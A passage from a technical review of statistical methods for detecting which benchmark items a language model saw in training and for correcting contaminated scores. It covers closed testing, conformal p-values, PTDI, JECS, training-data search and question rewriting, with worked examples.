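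Choosing groups in advance can therefore make a big difference. The difference was small in the body measurement example, where Goeman and Solari could have been confident of two relevant measurements instead of one if they had fixed the four beforehand. It is much larger in the example where a model saw two whole subjects of 50 items. If the auditor fixes the subjects in advance, each is almost certain to fail its own test. If the auditor picks out one of these subjects afterwards and uses closed testing on all 1,000 items with sums, the subject's scores add up to about 50, which is far too little to outweigh the low scores elsewhere, so the lower bound is zero.

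### Using clean controls

These calculations assume that the auditor knows how unseen items score. Magnani and colleagues developed a version of closed testing that uses a sample of clean controls instead. It gives each item the p-value

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1).

If 4 of 250 controls score at least as high as an item, the item's p-value is 5/251, or about 0.02. This calculation doesn't assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Because the auditor compares every item with the same controls, the p-values aren't independent, but the method uses tests that remain valid under this kind of dependence.

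Magnani and colleagues developed a closed testing method to count outliers, which are points that come from a different source than the controls. They tested it on 10,000 simulated particle collisions, of which up to 15% were outliers. Its lower bounds on the number of outliers were much more informative than the number of events that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure could identify individually. In another experiment, they applied closed testing to groups chosen for their high scores. The Simes test gave better bounds for very small groups, while tests that combine evidence from many points did better for moderately large ones.

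An auditor could use the same method to count items the model has seen, with the benchmark in place of the collisions. But the method would count any item that differs from the controls, whether or not the model saw it.

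## What does it take to name examples with a known error rate?

Closed testing can show that a model saw at least 18 of 1,000 items, but not which ones. A maintainer who wants to delete items needs a list of them and needs to know how much of it is likely to be wrong. Liu and colleagues designed Provable Training Data Identification (PTDI) for this purpose. It tests a separate null hypothesis for each item and limits the false identification rate, which is the average share of the list that the model never saw.

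A low rate of false alarms per item isn't enough when most items are unseen. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model saw only 1,000 of a million texts. A method flags 80% of the seen texts and only 0.1% of the unseen ones, but more than half of the texts it flags are unseen.

### Ranking an item among clean controls

PTDI works with any membership score. The auditor computes the score for every benchmark item and for n clean controls, then gives each item a conformal p-value. To do this, the auditor ranks the item among the controls from highest to lowest score and divides its rank by n + 1, as Magnani and colleagues did to count outliers. An unseen item is equally likely to have any rank, like the canonical order among the shuffles in the permutation test. With 49 controls, it has a 1 in 50 chance of ranking first, which gives a p-value of 0.02, and a 2 in 50 chance of ranking first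 or second, which gives a p-value of 0.04 or less.

The auditor doesn't need to know how seen items score, but the unseen items in the benchmark have to be exchangeable with the controls.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The auditor now has m p-values and a target α for the false identification rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure turns them into a list:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
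2. Compare the k-th lowest with a limit of kα/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no higher than its limit, and name the k items with the lowest p-values.

If the auditor names every item with a p-value of t or less, the list should contain at most about m × t unseen items by chance. If the list has k items, m × t/k is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of them named wrongly, and the limit in step 2 keeps this estimate at or below α.

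Here is an example with five items, 49 controls and a target of 20%:

| Item | Controls scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit | Rescaled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| D | 14 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| E | 34 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

B's p-value is above its limit, but C's is not, so the largest suitable k is 3 and the auditor names A, B and C.

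The 20% is an average over many such audits. This particular list has either no errors or at least one in three. Every p-value depends on the same controls, so an unlucky set can distort many of them at once. The procedure tolerates this kind of dependence, so the average still holds, but single lists vary. Liu and colleagues found that the error share varied less from run to run when they used more controls.

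### Rescaling by the exposed fraction

The procedure is stricter than it has to be, because it allows for the possibility that the model saw nothing. If the model saw half of the items, only the other half can be errors, and the false identification rate is at most half the target. PTDI uses up this slack by multiplying each p-value by the estimated share of unseen items. The last column of the table shows the result for an estimate of one half. D now has a value of 0.15, below its limit of 0.16, so the auditor names four items instead of three. (Five items are far too few to estimate the share, so the one half is just an assumption here.)

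The estimate of the share of unseen items comes from the highest p-values. Unseen items have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while seen items have mostly low ones. If all 1,000 items in a benchmark were unseen, about 100 would have p-values above 0.9. If only 60 do, then at most about 60% of the items are unseen.

A common estimator, from the statistician John Storey, counts all p-values above a fixed level such as 0.5. Some seen items have p-values in that range too, so it tends to overstate the unseen share. PTDI tries to estimate how densely the p-values are packed right at 1. It calculates

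f(b) = average of (1/b + 1) × p^(1/b)

over all items, where a small b puts nearly all the weight on p-values close to 1. It does this for two values, b and γb, and combines them to cancel most of the remaining bias:

estimated unseen share = (γ × f(b) − f(γb)) / (γ − 1).

Rescaling has the same effect as dividing the target by the estimated unseen share. If the model saw half the benchmark, a 10% target becomes 20%, which helps a lot. In the running example, where the model saw 100 of 1,000 items, the same target becomes only 11.1%.

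The estimate is also least reliable when the exposed fraction is small. Liu and colleagues tested it with Min-K% on ArXivTection, a collection of text from scientific papers. The typical error was about 3 percentage points when the true exposed fraction was 90%, but about 14 points, more than the fraction itself, when it was 10%. If the estimate is too high, the limits become too loose and the list may have a higher error rate than the guarantee allows. The rescaled version's guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large benchmark, while the unscaled version's holds at any size.

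An auditor who also has items the model is known to have seen can estimate the unseen share from averages:

(mean score of known seen items − mean of the benchmark) / (mean of known seen items − mean of the controls).

If these means are 1, 0.1 and 0, the share is 0.9. With a small correction for bias, this version found more seen items than the estimate from high p-values did.

### How many controls does a list need?

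With n controls, a conformal p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 items and a 10% target, the p-value for a list of one item must be at most 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001, so an auditor needs at least 9,999 controls to name a single item on its own.

With fewer controls, the auditor cannot name just a few items. If there are 500 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. The limit first reaches this value at k = 20, so the list is either empty or has at least 20 items. If it has 20 to 39 items, each of them must have scored higher than all 500 controls.

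| Clean controls | Shortest possible list, unscaled | Shortest possible list if the estimated exposed fraction is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 100 | 50 |
| 500 | 20 | 10 |
| 999 | 10 | 5 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1 |

In the running example with an efficacy of 1, only about four of the 1,000 items would typically score higher than all 500 controls, so the list would almost always be empty. With an efficacy of 3, about 50 of the 100 seen items would do so, and the auditor would easily reach 20.

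With 500 controls, an auditor can't use this procedure to name even an item that the model reproduces word for word unless at least 19 other items also stand out. Without those other items, the auditor would have to argue for that item separately.

### How many seen items did PTDI find?

Liu and colleagues tested PTDI on WikiMIA by repeatedly splitting the texts at random. The test set had about 460 seen and 398 unseen texts, with another 398 unseen texts as controls. Power here means the average share of seen texts that end up on the list. These are the results for GPT-NeoX-20B:

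| Target | Perplexity, unscaled | Perplexity, PTDI | Min-K%, unscaled | Min-K%, PTDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 10.9% | 7.7% | 28.7% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 53.3% |

Liu and colleagues say in their discussion that PTDI raised the power of Min-K% from 0.46% to 1.65% at the 10% target, but their table gives those numbers for perplexity. For Min-K%, it gives a rise from 1.69% to 5.90%. The relative gain is similar, but neither result would satisfy a maintainer, because even the better one misses 94% of the seen texts. Power was lower on two other models, at 3.8% and 2.5%.

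The shortage of controls explains part of this. With 398 controls and 858 texts, any non-empty unscaled list at the 10% target must contain at least 22 texts. The lists made with Min-K% contained about eight seen texts on average, so most runs must have produced an empty list.

The realised error rates stayed at or below their targets with every score, including in a test on images where the researchers varied the exposed fraction. This is reassuring, but the controls were a random part of the same collection as the unseen texts, and few auditors will have such ideal controls.

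### Rewritten copies instead of controls

*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Knockoff Inference-based Training data Detector (KTD), which generates synthetic "knockoff" versions of each text and compares the model's behaviour on the original with its behaviour on the knockoffs.

One form of the comparison uses the gradient, which describes how the model's parameters would change if it trained on the text. The gradient tends to be smaller for text the model has already learned. The auditor subtracts the average gradient size for the knockoffs from the gradient size for the original. Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, so this form doesn't work on closed models.

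Knockoff methods control errors through symmetry. If a text is unseen, the difference between it and its knockoffs should be as likely to fall on one side of zero as on the other. Suppose 40 texts have a large difference in the direction that suggests training, and 4 have one equally large in the opposite direction. Then about 4 of the 40 are probably unseen texts mistaken for training texts, an error rate of about 10%.

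Using knockoffs avoids the need for a separate set of matched controls, but each knockoff must match its original as closely as a control would. If generated text is systematically easier for the model than human text, the differences for unseen texts skew to one side, so the count on the other side no longer estimates the number of errors.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on WikiMIA and two sets of BBC news articles, and gave PTDI the same gradient-based score as KTD. With Pythia-1.4B on WikiMIA and a target of 5%, KTD's actual error rate was 13.1% and PTDI's was 4.9%. KTD also exceeded some targets on one of the news sets. On the other set, its error rate stayed within targets of 10% or more, but PTDI found more of the texts GPT-2 had seen. The comparison somewhat favours PTDI, because it had perfectly matched controls while KTD had to rely on generated text.

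### Combining several scores

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) also use conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, but with a more elaborate score. They combine several membership scores with a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability that a text was seen. To fit it, the auditor needs some texts known to be seen and others known to be unseen. The developer might supply these labels, but outsiders seldom have them.

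For long documents, the auditor cuts the text into chunks and gives each chunk a p-value, p, by comparing it with chunks from unseen documents. The auditor then averages the cotangent, cot(πp), over the chunks. The cotangent is 0 for a p-value of 0.5 and about 32 for a p-value of 0.01. If one of eight chunks has a p-value of 0.01 and the others have 0.5, the average is about 4, so a single memorised passage can make the whole document stand out. Finally, the auditor ranks the document's average among those of separate clean controls. Most benchmark questions are too short for chunking to matter.

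Niu and colleagues prove that the false identification rate (their "false discovery rate") is at most the target rate multiplied by the share of items that are unseen. This holds for any number of items, as long as the scores of the unseen items and the controls are exchangeable.

Their framework also has a dataset-level test, which measures whether scores from the suspect collection and the controls are further apart than scores within each group. This lets them compare detection with naming on the same texts. They drew many collections of 30 to 100 documents. The results below are for collections in which the model had seen half of the documents, with a significance limit of 0.05 for detection and a 10% target for naming:

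| Documents | How the model trained on them | AUC | Collections detected | Seen documents named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from the Pile | Pretraining | 0.76 | 75–100% | under 10% |
| Cosmopedia (synthetic explanations) | 10 passes of fine-tuning | 0.85 | 97–100% | under a third |
| HealthCareMagic (medical questions and answers) | 2 passes of fine-tuning | 0.97 | 100% | about 75% |

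The actual error rates stayed below 10% in all three. On the scientific papers, the test detected every collection of 100 documents, but the procedure named fewer than one in ten of the papers the model had seen. Even when the model had seen every paper in the collection, the procedure named only 11–13% of them.

The medical result shows that useful lists are possible after fine-tuning, even with only two passes through the data. But these were complete records with written answers, and the researchers could train their score on records they knew the model had seen. A multiple-choice question has much less text to memorise.

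An auditor has to choose the score before ranking the benchmark items, because cherry-picking is a problem here too. In *Optimized Conformal Selection*, Bai and Jin (2024) explain that keeping whichever score names the most items breaks the exchangeability between controls and unseen items, because that score may have been chosen for chance differences between the two groups. In their experiments, this pushed the error rate far above its target. Their method uses adjusted p-values and a separate limit for each item to choose among scores using the same data. They tested it on drug candidates and the reliability of language model outputs, and it could also be useful here.

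### Naming clean items instead

A maintainer mainly cares about the questions that stay in the benchmark. PTDI limits the share of uncontaminated questions among those removed, but it does not limit how much contamination remains.

In *Controllable Contamination Detection for Reliable LLM Evaluation with Statistical Guarantees*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that detectors meant to pick out the clean part of a benchmark often leave contaminated items in it. They propose FTD, a method with statistical guarantees, to address this.

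*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and Wei, 2026) addresses the same problem as PTDI, but for several models at once. It reverses the null hypothesis, which now states that at least one of the models was trained on the item. Rejecting this hypothesis puts the item on a list of clean items, and the procedure limits the average share of contaminated items on that list.

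The reversal also means that the controls must now be items every model has seen. An item's p-value for one model is low if nearly all of these controls look more like training data than the item does. The auditor uses the item's highest p-value across the models. If its p-values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.40, the auditor uses 0.40 and probably leaves the item off the list, because the third model may have seen it.

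An item's highest p-value across models is valid. If the item is contaminated, at least one model saw it, and the item's p-value for that model is valid. The highest p-value is at least as large, so it is no more likely to be low by chance.

If we make a separate clean list for each model and keep only the items that appear on every list, the share of contaminated items can exceed the target set for each list. Suppose two models have lists of 100 items, and each list includes 10 items that its model saw. If the lists share 40 items, up to 20 of those 40 could be contaminated. In a simulation with four models and a 10% target, 36.6% of the items on all the lists were contaminated, as were 76.3% of the items on at least one list.

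The highest p-value is very cautious when there are many models. If eight models all saw an item and their p-values were independent, the highest would be 0.5 or less only once in 256 cases, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would treat this as an even chance. Liu and colleagues therefore developed Joint Envelope Conformal Selection (JECS), which estimates how the highest p-values of contaminated items are really distributed. It looks at values above a threshold λ, where most items should be contaminated, and measures how densely they are packed just above λ. If this density is g, the estimated chance that a contaminated item falls below λ is

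F(λ) = λg / (1 + λg).

Below λ, JECS takes each item's new p-value from a straight line between zero and this point. With λ = 0.5 and g = 0.25, F(λ) is 0.11, and a highest p-value of 0.09 becomes 0.02.

In the simulation, JECS kept contamination to 3.8%. The researchers then fine-tuned 16 versions of a model on different parts of ArXivTection and measured the share of clean items that ended up on the list, again with a 10% target:

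| Base model and score | Highest p-value alone | JECS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B, Min-K%++ | 87% | 94% |
| LLaMA-7B, Min-K% | 6% | 72% |
| Pythia-6.9B, Min-K%++ | 9% | 45% |
| Pythia-6.9B, modified entropy | 0.4% | 4% |

Min-K%++ is a version of Min-K% that adjusts for how predictable each token is, and modified entropy is another membership score. Contamination stayed within the target throughout, including in a test with eight model families. About 100 seen controls were enough. A list of clean items can be long, which makes the limits much easier to meet. For a list of 500 out of 1,000 items at a 10% target, the limit is 0.05, which 19 controls can reach.

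The straight line in JECS is a safe estimate only if the true curve bends upwards and so never rises above the line. Liu and colleagues argue that a maximum naturally gives such a curve, but say this can fail if, for example, a developer has made one of the models unlearn certain items. JECS's guarantee, like PTDI's rescaling, holds only in the limit of a very large benchmark. It also covers only exact copies, so an item that a model saw in paraphrase or translation can count as clean.

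The choice of target also matters, because if 10% of the benchmark was in the models' training data, a maintainer can meet a 10% target by keeping everything. With a 1% target, even the best possible cutoff in the one-model example with an efficacy of 1 would keep only about 57 of the 900 clean items.

Finding the right seen controls may be the hardest part. Liu and colleagues suggest public training splits, sources that developers have disclosed and documents that regulators require. But a model may not have been trained on a public training split. OLMo 2, for example, was not trained on those of MMLU or DROP. Controls that the model did see can also mislead, because if they appeared 20 times in the training data and a leaked question appeared once, the leaked question will look clean by comparison.

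### When the controls are newer than the benchmark

All the methods that rank items among unseen controls assume that the controls match the benchmark's unseen items. Liu and colleagues suggest using private text or text written after the model's training data ended. New text is certainly unseen, but controls from 2026 may differ from a 2021 benchmark in topics, names and style.

In a real audit, the controls would be new but the benchmark's unseen items would be old. Older material usually scores as more familiar because the model's training data contains more about it, so the old unseen items would score higher than the controls and get low p-values. Although the seen and unseen texts in the WikiMIA experiment come from different periods, the experiment doesn't test this problem because its controls and unseen test items are both new.

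We can estimate the size of this effect from the earlier check, where Min-K% separated old from new Wikipedia text, none of which was in the training data, with an AUC of about 0.7. If the scores follow bell curves, that AUC corresponds to a shift of 0.74 standard deviations. Suppose an auditor compares an entirely clean benchmark of 1,000 items with many new controls that differ from it by this amount.

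With the unscaled procedure and a 10% target, the auditor would typically name a few items, none of which the model had seen. Rescaling makes this far worse. With matched controls, about 100 of the p-values would be above 0.9, but here only about 22 are. The auditor would conclude from this shortfall that the model saw 78% of the benchmark, rescale the p-values accordingly and name about 500 items. All of them would be unseen, despite the 10% target. PTDI's estimator puts even more weight on p-values close to 1, so its list would probably be longer.

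As with dataset-level tests, more controls would not help, and a mismatch in the other direction would hide real exposure.

Differences other than date can have the same effect. Niu and colleagues changed the mix of short and long answers among their medical controls and nothing else. When the controls had mostly long answers, the procedure named more of the records the model had seen, so an auditor who looked only at the length of the list would have preferred them. But when the model had seen 10% of the collection, the error rate with these controls rose above its 10% target.

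They also prove a limit on the damage. If δ is the largest difference in probability that the mismatch can make to any event involving the scores, then

false identification rate ≤ target × unseen share + δ.

This is more useful as a warning than as a correction. Because δ covers all the scores together, a small shift repeated over hundreds of items can make it large. To measure δ, the auditor would have to know how the benchmark's unseen items score, and therefore which items are unseen.

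As with the order test, an auditor can use a model released before the benchmark as a negative control. If the test lists any examples for that model, something other than training on the benchmark is producing low p-values. An empty list is weaker evidence, because a newer model may respond differently to the same mismatch.

Liu and colleagues suggest that future work could give more weight to controls that resemble the benchmark. This can correct only for differences the auditor has thought of and can measure, such as length or topic, and only if the controls include enough items of each kind.

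The best controls are still questions that the maintainer held back at random before publication. A maintainer with 2,000 questions could publish 1,000 and keep 1,000. A list with a 10% target error rate would then have to name at least ten questions. The held-back questions also have to stay private, which is harder to ensure once the maintainer has sent them to a company's model for scoring.

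## What does the score mean after suspected examples are removed?

A maintainer can delete the suspected items and score the model on the rest. The new score is only as reliable as the list of suspected items, which can wrongly include items the model has not seen and miss items it has. Most methods that flag items with a known error rate control only the first kind of mistake.

### Wrong deletions and missed items

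To trust the new score, a maintainer needs a limit on the share of remaining items that the model saw in training. PTDI's limit on wrong deletions doesn't provide one. For example, deleting nothing satisfies any limit on wrong deletions but leaves every seen item in the benchmark.

In the running example, the model saw 100 of 1,000 items and solves 90% of seen items and 60% of unseen ones. This table compares cutoffs that limit wrong deletions with cutoffs that limit the contamination left behind:

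| Efficacy | Limit | Seen items deleted | Unseen items deleted | Seen items left | Seen share of the rest | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% of deletions wrong | 74 | 8 | 26 | 2.8% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 1% of the rest seen | 91 | 46 | 9 | 1% | 60.3% |
| 1 | 10% of deletions wrong | 0.01 | 0.001 | 100 | 10% | 63.0% |
| 1 | 5% of the rest seen | 66 | 247 | 34 | 5% | 61.5% |

With an efficacy of 3, the procedure can limit wrong deletions and still remove most of the inflation. With an efficacy of 1, it deletes almost nothing under the same limit, so the benchmark stays 10% contaminated and the score stays at 63%. The maintainer could truthfully say that the procedure keeps wrong deletions to 10%, but readers might conclude that the benchmark is now clean.

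Limiting the remaining contamination can mean deleting many sound questions. In the last row, the maintainer deletes 313 items to halve the contamination, and 247 of them are unseen. This may still be worthwhile, because shrinking the benchmark raises the score's typical chance error only from about 1.5 points to 1.9.

These cutoffs assume that the maintainer knows how seen and unseen items score. Without that knowledge, the maintainer needs the reversed null hypothesis used in JECS and its controls, which are items the model is known to have seen, because failing to show that the model saw an item doesn't show that the item is clean. Liu and colleagues advise taking these controls from the benchmark's subject area and matching them on topic, length and, for code, programming language.

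### When easy questions look memorised

The table also assumes that whether an example is suspected is unrelated to its difficulty. But a model can assign a high probability to an answer because it memorised the question or because the question is easy. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (Sun, Zhan and Gales, 2026) points out that memorised and easy questions both have a low loss after contamination.

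Deleting easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model never saw the benchmark. Suppose an uncontaminated model solves 80% of a benchmark's 500 easy questions and 40% of its 500 hard ones, for a score of 60%. The maintainer deletes the 100 questions with the lowest loss, and 80 of them are easy. The model then solves 528 of the remaining 900, or 58.7%. The maintainer would wrongly conclude that contamination had inflated the score by 1.3 points.

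Sun, Zhan and Gales try to separate easy questions from memorised ones by training several copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. They expect the answer to an easy question to have a high probability in every copy, because many other training examples support it. The probability of a memorised answer should vary more between copies, because memorisation depends on when the question appeared in training.

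They then correct the model's answer probabilities instead of deleting questions. They multiply the correct answer's probability by 1 − 2σ, where σ is its standard deviation across the copies, and share the remainder among the other options. For example, a probability of 0.9 with a σ of 0.2 becomes 0.54. They leave low probabilities unchanged.

On two multiple-choice benchmarks, this method brought the model's answers closer to those of an uncontaminated model than paraphrasing the questions or reordering the options did. But it requires retraining the model several times with its original data, which only a developer can do. The experiments also used 3-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on the questions, and fine-tuning often leaves clearer traces than pretraining.

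### A separate list for each model

Different models have different benchmark items in their training data, so a maintainer might remove a different list for each model. The models' scores would then not be comparable, even if every list were exactly right, because each model would be scored on different items.

Suppose models A and B are equally good and, without contamination, would both solve 80% of a benchmark's 500 easy questions and 40% of its 500 hard ones. Model A was trained on 200 of the easy questions, and model B was trained on 200 of the hard ones. After the maintainer removes from each model's test exactly the questions it was trained on, A has 300 easy and 500 hard questions left and scores 55%. B has 500 easy and 300 hard ones left and scores 65%. The two models now appear to be 10 points apart.

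The maintainer can fix this by deleting any question that either model saw and scoring both on the other 600. They would both score 60%. But the common set shrinks as the number of models grows. If each of ten models saw a different random tenth of the benchmark, only about 35% of the questions would be unseen by all ten. (If the models learned the questions from the same web pages, more would survive.)

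With imperfect lists, the common set can also be more contaminated than the target allows, as in the four-model simulation by Liu and colleagues.

### Searching the training data for each question

When the training data is available, a text search can give direct evidence about a single item. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculated

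η = pieces found in the text collection / all pieces.

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, suspicious if it is between 20% and 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or more. For DCLM-baseline, a large collection of filtered web pages, 27.7% of the MMLU questions they sampled were dirty, as were 32.6% of the ARC-Challenge questions.

Some dirty items could not help a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues had a language model sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their answers in the benchmark's format, while 10.9% appeared without an answer. In a web crawl from January 2025, 30.2% appeared without an answer. Between 1% and 3% were false alarms, usually on very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" matched a line in an unrelated dialogue.

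Shared source passages are a bigger problem for reading benchmarks, where Xu, Liu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question. They classified 40.1% of the sampled SQuAD items as dirty based on matches in DCLM-baseline. But SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that DCLM-baseline contains the article. A maintainer who deleted these items could be removing questions that no model had seen.

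The search tool behind *Olmo 3* (2025) handles this better because it looks for the question first and uses a matching answer or passage only as supporting evidence. *K2-Horizon* (2026) adapted the same tool, requiring a run of eight matching tokens to start a match instead of the default five. It searched its training data for 208 benchmarks, but removed the matching documents only for the 18 on which it reports results, not for the other 190. Removing documents before training leaves the benchmark whole, so it avoids the problems of a shortened test.

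The K2-Horizon developers also warn that their search can't find paraphrased or translated items. Xu, Liu and colleagues' search is even stricter, because a difference in capital letters prevents a match. They found only 0.4% of MBPP's problems dirty in DCLM-baseline, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate of every MBPP problem in Olmo 3's training data. The studies searched different collections, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted as a match.

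To find paraphrases, developers compare meanings instead of strings. For *MegaScience* (2025), a set of science questions for training, the developers used numerical representations of meaning to find the five benchmark questions most similar to each training question. They deleted the training question if a language model judged any of the five to be a paraphrase. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) is more cautious about the last step. It lets the language model answer "uncertain" as well as "clean" or "contaminated", and the model's instructions say that similarity scores are "retrieval signals, not conclusions". A maintainer could use the same three labels for benchmark items, since allowing only yes or no hides how many cases are borderline.

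The result also depends on which web pages the developer used. Xu, Liu and colleagues run a website, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, that reports dirty items in successive web crawls. In three consecutive crawls from 2025, the dirty share of GSM8K was 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3%. The share for MGSM, which reuses 250 GSM8K problems, rose and fell in the same crawls, so a copy of most of GSM8K was probably online for a short time. An outsider who doesn't know which crawls a developer used can't tell from these figures which questions the model saw, or whether the developer filtered them out.

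### Choosing an overlap threshold by its effect on scores

Singh and colleagues used scores to decide how much of a question has to appear in the training data before it counts as seen. They reasoned that a useful measure of overlap should flag items on which the model has an unfair advantage.

For each possible threshold, they calculated the estimated gain (the full score minus the score on the unflagged part). They then chose the threshold with the highest

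z = estimated gain / (σ / √N),

where σ is the standard deviation of the item results and N is the number of unflagged items. The denominator guards against thresholds that leave too few items to give a reliable score. In the running example, a perfect list gives a gain of 3 points and a denominator of about 1.6, so z is about 1.9. Even a perfect list can therefore fall just short of the usual cutoff of about 2.

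The study tested four overlap measures on 13 benchmarks and seven models. The best measure was the length of the longest matching run of tokens as a share of the whole item. It found a significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the others. Adding up all the matches worked less well because a question can share many stock phrases with unrelated documents.

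The best thresholds were often low. On MMLU, they were between 8% and 12%, so a matching run covering about a tenth of an item was enough to be associated with a higher score. Xu, Liu and colleagues' 80% limit for a dirty item uses a different measure of overlap, but it could miss many such items. Singh and colleagues also found that requiring runs of more than eight tokens, or more than one appearance in the training data, missed items on which models did better. They think mistakes like these explain why some developers had reported little effect from contamination.

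A higher score on flagged items doesn't prove that the model memorised them, though. Suppose an overlap measure flags 400 of the easy questions in the earlier uncontaminated benchmark of 500 easy and 500 hard questions, because they use common phrases. The model scores 60% on the full benchmark and 46.7% on the remaining 600 questions. The estimated gain is 13.3 points and z is 6.7, although the model was trained on none of the questions.

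Singh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that their method can compare only measures already likely to detect contamination, because a search through arbitrary measures could favour those that flag easy items. Their evidence is correlational, and a causal test would require retraining the model without the flagged text. The method also counts an item as a false alarm if the model saw it but didn't benefit from it. This is reasonable for correcting a score, but it doesn't list what was in the training data.

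### Checking a correction question by question

Researchers often judge a correction by whether it brings the average score back to that of an uncontaminated model, but errors on different questions can cancel out in that average.

In the running example, suppose the maintainer deletes 50 of the 100 seen items and 50 easy unseen ones, and the model had answered 45 of each correctly. It has 540 correct answers left out of 900, or 60%. This is the score it would have earned on the full benchmark without contamination, even though 50 seen items remain. An equally good model that had seen none of the items would have solved 30 of the first 50 deleted items and 45 of the easy ones, so it would score 58.3% on the same 900 items. The contaminated model still has an unfair lead of 1.7 points.

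Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, measured this kind of cancellation for methods that keep every question and change how the contaminated model generates its answers. They trained a clean version of Llama-2-7B, then trained it further on 660 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions to make a contaminated version. For each question, they drew 50 answers from each model and recorded the share that were correct, which they call the solve probability.

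If Δ is the corrected model's solve probability minus the clean model's, the usual measure is the size of the average Δ. Hou and colleagues instead average the size of Δ on each question. They also report a grouped version, which first averages over questions that the clean model finds about equally hard and then over the groups. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Correction | Inflation left | Over-correction | Gap between averages | Average error per question | Grouped error |
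|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 2.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| LNE-blocking | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 12.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| Make every answer wrong | 0 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

The gap between averages is the difference between the first two columns, and the average error per question is their sum. LNE-blocking, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, estimates how contaminated each question is and suppresses the model's preferred answer accordingly. Its averages almost match because it suppresses answers too much on some questions and too little on others, and these errors nearly cancel.

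The last row shows why the questions are grouped. The clean model rarely solves most of them, so a method that makes every answer wrong comes close to the clean model's accuracy on most questions. Its ungrouped error is lower than the error with no correction, but its grouped error is by far the worst.

Their new method, RailCap, first records the contaminated model's most likely answer to each question. Whenever the last four tokens of a new answer match four consecutive tokens in the recorded answer, RailCap lowers the probability of the next recorded token to that of the second most likely token. This makes the model less likely to repeat a memorised answer but still allows it to. RailCap had the lowest grouped error in all six of their settings, but an error of 19 points per question is still large. Some of it is sampling noise, since two sets of 50 answers from the same clean model differed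 by about 4 points per question.

This check needs an uncontaminated copy of the model. Researchers can make one for an experiment, but a maintainer auditing a commercial model usually can't. Researchers can therefore use experiments to learn which correction methods to trust, but not to verify the corrected score of a particular commercial model.

### Rewriting and replacing questions

A maintainer can also rewrite suspected questions so that memorised answers no longer help. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing this on ten models and five benchmarks, and judged them question by question with two measures:

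fidelity = share of questions on which a clean model's result is the same before and after rewriting

resistance = share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models have the same result.

A useful rewrite of the benchmark needs both fidelity and resistance. The unchanged benchmark has perfect fidelity but may have low resistance, while replacing it with an unrelated test could give high resistance but low fidelity.

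These are some of the results on MMLU after one pass of training on the benchmark mixed with other data:

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Combine six changes to questions and options | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| Write a harder question on the same topic | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Small edits to the questions barely helped, and large ones changed what the questions tested. One rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. No rewrite that kept the original meaning had significantly better resistance than the unaltered version on all five benchmarks, though some worked well on one. Translation into Chinese scored about 0.96 on both measures on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places, but only about 0.74 on GSM8K.

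These results assume that the ten models had not seen the benchmarks before the experiment. Sun, Wang and colleagues kept only models that passed three contamination tests, including Min-K% and the order test, but the audits of such tests show that passing is weak evidence that a model has not seen a benchmark. The assumption is safest for RepliQA, which came out in December 2024, after the models.

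New questions written by experts avoid memorised answers, but they are expensive. Sun, Wang and colleagues report that GPQA's 448 questions cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. In the example with an efficacy of 3, replacing the 82 deleted questions at that price would cost about $22,000. The replacements would also need to match the difficulty of the deleted questions, or new scores wouldn't be comparable with old ones, and they can leak too once they are published.

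### Watermarking a benchmark before release

Before publishing a benchmark, a maintainer can make later contamination easier to detect. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) use a language model to reword each question, adding a hidden statistical pattern called a watermark.

Before the language model writes each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The maintainer raises the probability of green tokens, so the reworded question contains more of them than chance would produce. In one example, 73% of the tokens were green, and the question still read naturally.

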